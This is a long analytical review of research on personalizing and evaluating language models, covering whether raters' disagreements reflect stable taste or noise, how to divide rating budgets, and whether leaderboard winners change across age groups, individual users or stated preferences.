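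So most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people, not from adapting to each one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already adapt somewhat, because people with different tastes also ask different questions. Descriptions probably did poorly in large part because their answers were shorter. Kirk and colleagues used only Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and they expect better results from stronger models.

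Stronger models don't seem to have solved the problem. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared real and synthetic data at three stages: extracting facts about users from past conversations, choosing which facts are relevant to a new prompt, and using them in an answer. The share of extracted facts that human judges considered doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. The model might infer from a single translation request that someone was learning French, or attribute the experience in a fictional cover letter to the user.

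In the final stage, Zhang and colleagues gave five models only the facts that people had judged relevant. Even so, human judges considered 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than a generic one. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only slightly better than generic ones on average, and those from some other models were worse. AI judges consistently rated personalization more highly than people did. Several of them gave extra credit for mentioning a fact about the user, as in "given your interest in machine learning", even when the rest of the answer had barely changed. The human judges showed almost no such preference.

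These three judges were estimating what would suit somebody else, and their ratings correlated at only about 0.33. The users themselves might have liked the personalized answers more, or found them more intrusive. A small study with actual users could be more informative than a large one with substitutes. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested personalized research reports on real users, found errors that AI judges had missed, and concluded that simulated benchmarks are only preliminary tests.

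Real users also change over time. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares records of real people's behaviour over three months with an older dataset of synthetic users. The real people's interests drifted at an average rate of 0.63, compared with 0.17 for the synthetic users, and changed more smoothly. PersonalLLM's users have fixed weights, so they don't change. Zollo and colleagues suggest adding shifting preferences.

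None of these studies tests PersonalLLM's mixtures directly. In a fairly simple test, researchers could ask a few hundred people to choose among the eight answers to a few dozen of PersonalLLM's prompts. They could then check whether people disagree on the same prompts as the mixtures do. They could also fit a set of ten weights to some of each person's choices and check whether it predicts the rest better than the majority's favourite does.

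## Whether disagreement is stable taste or unreliable judgment

A separate score for each user makes sense only if users' preferences are stable enough to measure. If the historian picks the Colosseum today and would pick it again next week, a pooled score loses information about a lasting preference. But if the choice was close to a coin flip, a personal score mostly records chance, and it is better to pool many votes so that the errors average out. A ranking that represents every large group can tolerate some random votes, but the groups' preferences must still be stable.

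Most benchmarks can't settle the matter, because they ask each person about each pair of answers only once.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers have worked on how to combine people's ratings without first asking whether the ratings are preferences at all. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. They sort ratings into four kinds:

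- Non-attitude: the person has no view, but answers because the task requires it.
- Constructed preference: the person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it may change with the wording or context.
- Measurement artifact: the person misunderstands the task, misuses the scale or doesn't read the answer.
- Genuine preference: the person has a real view, though it may still be unsettled.

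Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight non-attitudes, fix the task when it produces artifacts, and use methods for representing diverse users only when preferences are genuine. Constructed preferences are harder to deal with. The researchers accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

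Their first test uses PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 recruited participants held with 21 models in late 2023 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants wrote their own prompts, some about their values or controversial subjects. They rated the first answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn.

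Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted 136 (20%) as inconsistent because the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 had both the same prompt and the same answer. In the others, people may have liked one answer more than the other. In 44 of the 65, the answers also came from the same model, and the researchers read and classified these cases.

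| Kind of rating | Cases | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% |

One person wrote "Hello", the model offered to help, and the person rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain all three scores. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Someone else gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt, which looks like a failure to read the answer.

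The 57% does not mean that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes, because all 44 cases in the table were included for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The "Hello" exchange alone provides three pairs of ratings, which may be three of the 44 cases.

In some of these cases, the person may have scored both copies of an answer at the same time. A model that gave two answers at each later turn could produce the same words twice, and the person would see them together. That would explain how someone gave both 100 and 50 to the same reply, which answered a thank-you message and mentioned investing money. Scoring identical answers differently on one screen is still an error, but it doesn't show that the person's views change from day to day.

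### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The second test uses harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, they expected one prompt to be rated more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail.

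One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. For the three pairs of equivalent prompts, people's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. For the other four pairs, in which one prompt was supposedly milder, people scored that prompt more than 15 points higher 8% of the time.

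Ghafouri and colleagues also give a higher inconsistency rate of 36%, or 240 of 673 comparisons. They count every gap of at least 15 points, although 392 of the comparisons come from the four pairs where they expected a gap. The 17% rate is a better measure of inconsistency, but it depends on the three pairs really being equivalent. On average, participants rated the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, so many may have seen a real difference. A pair of questions about security research is stronger evidence of inconsistency, because the average ratings were only about 1 point apart, yet 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart.

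### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' most prominent result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here, and doesn't involve repeated or reworded prompts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

Inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

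A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. But Li and colleagues varied how harmful the prompts were, so a person has good reason to rate prompts on the same theme differently. Someone who rates five prompts about self-harm 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95 has a higher ratio than someone who gives all five 90, whose ratio is 0, but may have read them more carefully.

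The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority label. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the half with lower ratios flipped the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the half with higher ratios flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to add these together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but removing the less consistent half changed only 17 labels, or 11.3%. Removing half the raters at random would surely also flip some labels on borderline prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

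They also report that filtering shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

People with lower ratios tended to rate prompts as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. Alternatively, people who object to a whole subject may rate every prompt about it as very harmful, while more permissive people distinguish between prompts. In that case, the filter would remove a point of view along with any noise.

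### Different readings of "helpful"

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect when raters interpret a question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could give exactly the same ratings a month later and pass every repeat test, even though they disagree with one another because they read the word differently.

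To detect whether raters understand a question differently, researchers can interview them about what they thought it meant. They can also look for questions on which two groups diverge even though they answer similar questions alike. Or they can ask separately which answer is more informative, more supportive and more practical. Raters who agree on all three but disagree about which answer is more helpful are interpreting or weighing "helpful" differently.

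When raters interpret a rating question differently, Ghafouri and colleagues would improve the question rather than personalize the model. That is clearly right if raters are trying to apply a company's standard and have misunderstood it. It's less clear when people judge answers to their own questions, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "practical" may also want practical answers. Asking people which answer they would rather receive avoids some of this ambiguity.

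### Evidence that people differ systematically

Other studies suggest that much disagreement has recognizable causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted their causes into ten categories. They concluded that style, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. These were the main causes, and a disagreement could have more than one:

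| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

This is good evidence against treating every dissenting vote as a mistake. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes by comparing the answers, without showing raters the same pairs again. An entry under "length" means that length could explain the disagreement about that pair. It doesn't establish that the person who chose the short answer usually prefers short answers. Ghafouri and colleagues might call some of these choices constructed preferences.

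PRISM provides weaker evidence. In one cluster of nearly identical prompts asking whether God exists, seven participants were religious and seven were not. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was the same, but participants saw answers from different sets of models, so they weren't necessarily judging the same text.

PluriHarms has stronger evidence of lasting differences, because some of a person's ratings help predict the rest. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts from ratings of the other 100. Its average error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale when it was given the person's own ratings, and about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings. Random errors on the first 100 prompts would not help predict the other 50, so people must differ in ways that carry over from prompt to prompt.

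Part of that improvement may come from how people use the scale. Someone who rates everything 20 points above average is easy to predict, but may rank the prompts the same way as everyone else. Pairwise comparisons would remove this difference in scale use.

The raters' demographic and psychological traits helped much less. They explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Most of the variance came from the prompts, which limits how high these figures could go. Still, people's past judgments seem to be a better guide to their preferences than their age or politics, which is another reason to be wary of persona prompting.

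### Asking the same person again

Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. The most relevant measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which examines whether people like answers that use a chatbot's memories of them. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history and chose the one they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

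| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the remaining people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Strong preferences plausibly last longer than slight ones, but in a sample this small the gap could easily be chance. The researchers still took the gap seriously enough to test their reward model only on strong preferences.

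An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with fairly clear preferences. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Two equally reliable people who share that favourite will also agree with each other 68% of the time, even though their tastes are identical. An agreement rate between people therefore shows little about taste until researchers compare it with how often people repeat their own choices.

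*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measures how consistently participants agreed with themselves and with each other, although they rated how similar two answers were rather than which they preferred. When participants saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, their scores never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Agreement between participants was much weaker. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, it was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Consistent raters can therefore disagree a lot with each other, perhaps because they have different ideas of what "similar" means.

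Repeat judgments are also what the reliability-weighted labels of Huang and colleagues lack.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Every repeated rating uses money that could pay for another prompt or another rater. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between *N* items and *K* raters per item. They built a simulator and fitted it to five sets of human labels, including ratings of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. The simulator generates labels for people and for two models, one whose labels follow the same distribution as people's and one whose labels include extra noise. They then looked for the values of *N* and *K* that let a statistical test detect which model was better.

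If a benchmark checks only whether a model matches the majority label, adding items usually helps more than adding raters. Each item gives one hit or miss, however many people rated it. For a model that matches the majority 80% of the time, the standard error of its score is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 items and 5.7 with 50. Extra raters can still correct some wrong majority labels.

A benchmark that checks whether a model reproduces the range of opinion needs more raters per item. Suppose people and a model both split 60 to 40 on every item. With three ratings per item from each, their observed splits will differ by about 30 percentage points on average, just by chance. Adding items makes the estimate of this false difference more precise but doesn't reduce it. With 20 ratings per item from each, the difference falls to about 12 points, and with 100 it falls to less than 6.

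Pandita and colleagues found that measures sensitive to the full distribution of ratings worked better with more raters. For every dataset, a budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare the choice between more items and more raters per item to reviewing a restaurant by having 1,000 people try one meal each or having 20 people try the same 50 meals. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

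A small panel of raters can easily miss that the public is divided. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), raters split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on about a quarter of conversations. If opinion is evenly divided, three randomly chosen raters will all agree a quarter of the time.

The simulator in *Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as independent, but real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks who gave each rating. With this change, for one measure of the gap between distributions, the best number of raters per item in a chatbot safety dataset rose from 40 to 100, with the budget still at 1,000 ratings. In a dataset of toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20, and the required budget rose from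 500 to 1,000 ratings.

In all of this work, *K* is the number of different people, not repeated judgments by one person, so increasing *K* doesn't show whether those who disagreed would disagree again.

### A design that separates taste from error

To separate stable taste from unreliable judgment, researchers need several people to judge the same comparisons, and each person to judge some of them twice. In PluriHarms, 100 people judged each prompt, but nobody judged the same prompt twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes repeated judgments, but participants judged answers to their own questions, so researchers can't compare different people's choices on the same pair.

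With both kinds of data, the calculation is simple. Let *p* be a person's chance of choosing A over B on any one occasion, and let *m* be the average of *p* across people. Then:

Agreement with oneself = average of *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement between two people = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

The first minus the second equals twice the variance of *p* between people. If the difference is zero, everyone has the same tendency and the disagreement is all error. A larger difference means more of the disagreement is stable taste. This distinguishes two populations that both give A 73 of 100 votes:

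| Population | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 73% chance of choosing A | 61% | 61% |
| 73% always choose A and 27% always choose B | 100% | 61% |

A modest study might have 20 people compare the same 50 pairs of answers and repeat 15 of them a week or two later, for 1,300 judgments in all. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They suggest a basic check could repeat only 5% to 8% of items, adding about $250 to a $5,000 budget. But at 5%, each person would have to judge 300 items to reach 15 repeats, so a short study has to repeat a larger share.

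People who remember their first choice may repeat it just to be consistent, so the study should hide earlier choices, reverse the order of the answers and wait long enough before asking again. It should also include several pairs of answers that differ in the same way, such as in length, to test whether a taste carries over from one prompt to another. Rewording a few prompts would test whether choices depend on the phrasing. Asking separately how informative, supportive and practical each answer is would help identify people who interpret "helpful" differently.

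## Whether the winning model changes when users are separated

People can have stable, conflicting tastes and still be best served by the same model. If one chatbot gives a historian the best history and a food lover the best food advice, a single leaderboard is enough for both. Researchers can rank the models separately for different groups or individuals to see whether the same one comes first. But each separate ranking uses only some of the votes, so a different winner may be due to chance.

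### Rankings by age, politics and ethnicity

HUMAINE is a leaderboard run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. For it, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner or called a tie, and compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. Petrova and colleagues recruited from 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics.

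Their statistical model extends Bradley–Terry to allow for ties and for differences between groups:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here θ is a model's baseline score, *u* is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and ν sets how common ties are. Suppose A's baseline is 0.1 above B's, and ν is 0.22. With no adjustments, A wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 41% and the rest are ties. If the adjustments for younger users favour B by 0.3, B wins 48% of their comparisons and A wins 42%.

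The adjustments start near zero and grow only as far as the votes support, so a few odd votes in one group can't move its ranking far. Petrova and colleagues weight each group by its share of the population to get the overall ranking. A model's score is its expected total points from one comparison with each of the other 27 models, counting a tie as half a point.

The results partly support both sides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the true leader. An earlier version of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, with 21,352 participants and 27 models, put the probability at 97%, so the lead held up as more data came in. Gemini also ranked first among older users in both countries.

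Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among British people of the same age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Across all models, rank within an age group differed from overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

These findings are compatible because the 95.6% describes an average over the whole population, not the share of people who prefer Gemini or the chance that it leads in every group. The shifts are also moderate. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would place a model about 9.3 places apart on average, so even the age groups mostly agree with the overall order.

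Some of the movement must be sampling error. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and 28 models form 378 pairs, so each pair was compared only five to seven times on average within a group. Below the top two models, the margins of error overlap closely, and small errors can move a model several places. Petrova and colleagues don't report how far ranks would shift between random groups of the same size.

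The other two figures offer a rough substitute. The age, political and ethnic groups were of similar size, so sampling error should affect them to a similar degree. If it accounts for at most 1.3 places among ethnic groups, it probably doesn't account for all of the 2.8 places among age groups. (The comparison isn't exact, because the statistical model lets more noise through where it finds larger differences.)

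A real difference between age groups could still come from what people ask about rather than which answers they prefer. Participants chose their own topics. If younger people asked more about technology and older people more about health, their model rankings could differ even if everyone wanted the same kind of answer. Separating these explanations would require comparing younger and older people on the same topics.

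The model also assumes that effects add up, so that being over 55 changes someone's preferences equally whether they vote Labour or Conservative. Petrova and colleagues checked this using how often people called a tie. Combinations of traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates that they examined. The largest departure from additivity was 8.5 percentage points, in the UK, where some combinations were rare. One combination had only 26 observations, which gives its tie rate a standard error of about 6 points. Tie rates measure how decisive people are, not which model they prefer, so this check is weak evidence of whether the group rankings are right.

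Prolific had expanded its leaderboard to 54 models by July 2026, with Google holding the top three places, according to Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*. Terra, the everyday version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, entered at 27th after a day of testing. It averaged 24th across the American groups and 27th across the British ones. Bhatia warns that about 1,100 comparisons per model are enough to place it in a tier but not to fix its exact rank. The three-place gap is therefore weak evidence that the two countries rate Terra differently.

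Ranks can also make models look further apart than they are. Terra ranked 16 places below GPT-5.2 Chat, but Bhatia estimates that Terra would win 43% of comparisons between them. Someone who picked the wrong one would usually not lose much.

### Rankings for 115 individual users

HUMAINE's participants made about one comparison each, far too few for personal rankings. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used a 2023 Chatbot Arena dataset with 20 models and 13,383 users, and kept only the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models separately for each of these users and compared each ranking with the global one, leaving out models the user had never seen.

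Each ranking has two versions. The first uses Elo, the chess rating system, which starts every model at 1,000 points and updates the scores after each vote. A win over an equally rated opponent earns 16 points. The second uses the Bradley–Terry model, fitted to all of a user's votes at once.

| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the global ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Range across users | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
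| Users with a correlation below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |

Gârbacea and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that a global leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

The users averaged 59 queries each. If each query led to one vote between two models, a typical user saw each of the 20 models about six times. A user with the minimum of 25 votes saw each model two or three times on average. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) estimate in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* that someone would have to compare dozens of models on hundreds of prompts to get a stable personal ranking.

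A rough calculation shows how much damage six appearances can do. Suppose all 115 users have exactly the same preferences, and the models' true win rates are evenly spread between 30% and 70%. The standard deviation of the true rates is then about 12 percentage points. With six comparisons, chance alone gives each observed win rate a standard error of about 20 points. The expected correlation between a user's observed win rates and the true ones is roughly

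12 / √(12² + 20²) ≈ 0.5.

With only 25 votes, the correlation falls below 0.4. If the true rates ran from 20% to 80%, the correlation with 59 votes would be closer to 0.7. So users with identical tastes might produce an average not far from 0.43.

The Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04 is stranger. It comes from the same votes by the same people as the Elo figure of 0.43, so the gap can't come from a difference in taste. This counts against Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo averages away.

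Sparse data is a known problem for the Bradley–Terry model. If a model wins all of its comparisons, no finite score fits best, because a higher score always fits slightly better. This would happen often here, since a model that truly wins 80% of the time has a 26% chance of winning all six comparisons. The scores can then depend heavily on single votes and on when the software stops searching. Even so, perfect records mostly go to good models, which should keep the correlation well above zero. The near-zero average may therefore come from a problem in the fitting or the code, and it would be worth rerunning the analysis before drawing conclusions from it.

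The significance tests also don't show that tastes differ. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, the value expected if personal rankings were unrelated to the global one. They would need to show that the correlations were lower than they would be if all users shared one ranking.

They also tried to predict each user's scores from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Predicting the average for everybody gave an error of 0.688 on their scale for Elo scores, and adding topic and style reduced it to 0.450. This suggests real individual differences, but the improvement is probably exaggerated, because they trained the predictor on only 97 users, with 778 numbers describing each, and chose its design by its error on the same 18 users they tested it on. Any real improvement could partly reflect which models are good at which topics.

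The dataset covers models from 2023, and the gaps between them may not resemble the gaps between current models. The 115 users are also fewer than 1% of the people in the dataset, and they were selected because they voted unusually often.

### Separating taste from sampling error

Two checks would show whether these users really differ. Researchers could run both on the existing votes because, unlike a test-retest study, neither requires anyone to repeat a judgment.

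The first is to simulate users who all share the global ranking:

1. Keep the exact pairs of models that each of the 115 users saw.
2. Replace each vote with a random result, using the chances of a win, loss or tie that the global ranking implies.
3. Rank the models for each simulated user with the same code, and average the correlations with the global ranking.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and see where the real average falls.

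If the simulated averages are also around 0.43 for Elo, the study has found no sign that the users differ. If they are around 0.65, something besides sampling error is making the real users' rankings differ from the global ranking. The same simulation would test the Bradley–Terry code, because simulated users who share one ranking should not have an average correlation near zero with that ranking.

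The second check is to divide each person's votes into two random halves, rank the models from each half, and see how well the two rankings agree. Low agreement means little by itself. In the earlier example, where everybody has the same preferences, the rankings from two halves of one person's votes would have a correlation of only about 0.16, and so would rankings from two different people's halves. If people have their own tastes, the two halves of a person's votes should agree better with each other than with other people's halves. Averaged over 115 users, even a fairly small difference should be visible.

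This second check doesn't separate a user's taste from the topics they ask about. Someone who asks only about history will have history questions in both halves, so results from the two halves may match because certain models are good at history. A stricter version would compare each user with others who ask similar questions.

Better statistical methods can also extract more information from each vote. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives each user a separate score for every item, but assumes that the scores depend on a few features that the items share. If two features, such as length and warmth, explained most of what people like about 20 models, a vote on one wordy model would also help predict the user's opinion of the others. The method also estimates the uncertainty in the resulting rankings. Aiyer and Shao assume nothing about how one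 user's values relate to another's, or how a user's values for different models relate. This is safer if the features are wrong, but it means they need repeated comparisons from the same person.

### Rankings built from stated preferences

Another approach is to ask people what they want instead of using their voting history. Jia and colleagues built a leaderboard on which users can choose topics and describe the answers they prefer. They started with 10,794 votes from LMArena on creative and everyday prompts. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the answer pairs and considered both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases.

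For each pair of answers, GPT-4o listed reasons someone might prefer each one. Jia and colleagues used these reasons to train what they call a customizable reward model. It takes a stated preference, a prompt and two answers, and predicts which answer fits the preference better. To rank 12 models, they collected answers to 522 prompts and had the reward model compare each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

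The winner depended heavily on the stated preference. These are the ranks of four of the 12 models:

| Model | No stated preference | Detailed | Concise | Creative and inspiring | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 12 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The ranking of models almost reverses between "detailed" and "concise", with 59 of the 66 pairs of models swapping places. Jia and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of −0.83, where −1 is a perfect reversal. The ranking with no stated preference, which came from a different reward model, was closer to the "detailed" ranking, with a correlation of 0.43.

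This result shows that one pooled ranking can hide large differences between models. A reversal this large is also very unlikely to be sampling error, because both rankings used the same 522 prompts and answers. But the comparison doesn't measure how many people want concise answers, or how strongly they want them. If 95% of users preferred detail, the ordinary leaderboard would suit nearly everyone.

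People also didn't judge these rankings. The reward model identified the intended answer about 97% of the time, but the intended answer was whichever one GPT-4o had written a reason for preferring. In half of the test cases, this was the opposite of how the original user had voted. A person who asks for concise answers might still choose a longer one when it contains something useful. A simple test would be to ask people for their preferences first, then have them vote without seeing the models' names.

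*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing benchmarks instead of new answers. A standard benchmark counts every question equally, but this method gives each question its own weight and adjusts the weights until the total scores put a set of models in a given order of preference. For each pair of models, it uses the same penalty that developers use to train reward models. The weighted benchmark can then rank models outside the original set.

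They tested this with 21,065 questions and more than 4,000 models. They learned the weights from smaller models, then ranked those with at least 70 billion parameters. For one measure of helpfulness, the correlation with the target ranking was 0.15 with equal weights, 0.49 with the single most suitable task, and 0.71 with the learned weights. For another measure of helpfulness, the correlation with the learned weights was only 0.33.

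In principle, the historian and the food lover could each get their own weights, and so their own winner, from the same test results, but each would first have to rank a large number of models. Gutierrez and colleagues needed around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions for good results. As few as 20 models could be enough, but they identified those 20 by trying many sets and couldn't find a way to choose them in advance.

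Their target preferences also came from reward models rather than people. So the experiment shows that a benchmark can fit a reliable preference ranking, but it doesn't show whether real people's rankings differ. If the target were one of the 115 personal rankings from Chatbot Arena, the weights would be fitted to much of the noise in that ranking.

### First places that depend on a few votes

Even a leaderboard with tens of thousands of votes can have an uncertain winner. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

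| Ranking | Votes or games | Number removed to change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped the ranks of two preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, once on a prompt about Python packages and once on a prompt about C++ projects. Upsets like these affect scores the most. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss moves its score about nine times as much as a win. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it picked the GPT-4 version's answer both times. The voters may have made mistakes or wanted a simpler answer.

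The researchers got this result by searching for the two most damaging votes, so it is less alarming than it sounds. When they removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On all the other rankings, the leader stayed the same every time.

It is still good evidence that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied. When Huang and colleagues left out the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the winner, and when they left out the second to fifth models, they had to remove 63. First place was also harder to change when models with overlapping margins of error could share a rank. Changing which models shared first place then took 29 votes.

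Near-ties at the top also occur among newer models. On a preference leaderboard run by Scale AI, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have shared first place, with about 8,500 and 8,400 votes. Even with that many votes, each model's win rate has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point in either direction.

When two models tie, removing votes can't show whether users are indifferent between them or divided over them, so none of this measures disagreement between users.

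### When a different winner is informative

Near-ties make changes of winner look more meaningful than they are. If the two best models were equally good for everybody, chance would decide which one led in each group, and nearly half of HUMAINE's 22 groups might have a different winner from the overall ranking. Someone could then report that the best model depends on who is asked, even though people's preferences between the two models were the same.

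It is more useful to test whether the gap between two models varies across groups by more than sampling error would explain. If A wins 55% of its comparisons with B among older users and 45% among younger users, about 400 direct comparisons in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the figures are 52% and 48%, about 2,500 in each group are needed. A's lead can be statistically significant among older users and not among younger ones even when it is the same size in both groups, so that result alone doesn't show that the groups differ.

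The groups should also be comparable in other respects. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's arena, has published a weekly leaderboard since November 2025. It describes the ranks as indicative rather than definitive, because they depend on the prompts, who uses the site and who chooses to vote. If its winner differs from Arena's, this may be because French users want different things, because they ask different questions or, as with Arena's results by language, because some models are better at the language.

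Magistral's ranking by age does fairly well on these tests. In both countries, the model drops from first or second place among younger users to fifth or tenth among older ones, a much larger change than two tied leaders swapping places. Its first place among young Americans is less certain, because a narrow lead over Gemini there could easily be chance. So HUMAINE gives decent evidence that age affects how much people like some models, and weaker evidence that young Americans should choose a different model.

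A company with mostly young users could answer that question for itself by having a few hundred of them compare its two leading candidate models directly. If they split almost evenly, either model will suit most of them, and the company may do better to choose on price or speed.

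## Whether the answers offered are varied enough to reveal disagreement

Users may split evenly between two models because the models gave them nearly the same answers. People can only reveal a preference among the answers they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If every candidate answer is secular, religious users have to pick a secular answer, and their votes will look much like everyone else's.

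*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a large study by the technology company Meta. The researchers tested whether people want a wider range of answers than models usually give, then built Community Alignment, a dataset with more varied answers.

### A survey in five countries

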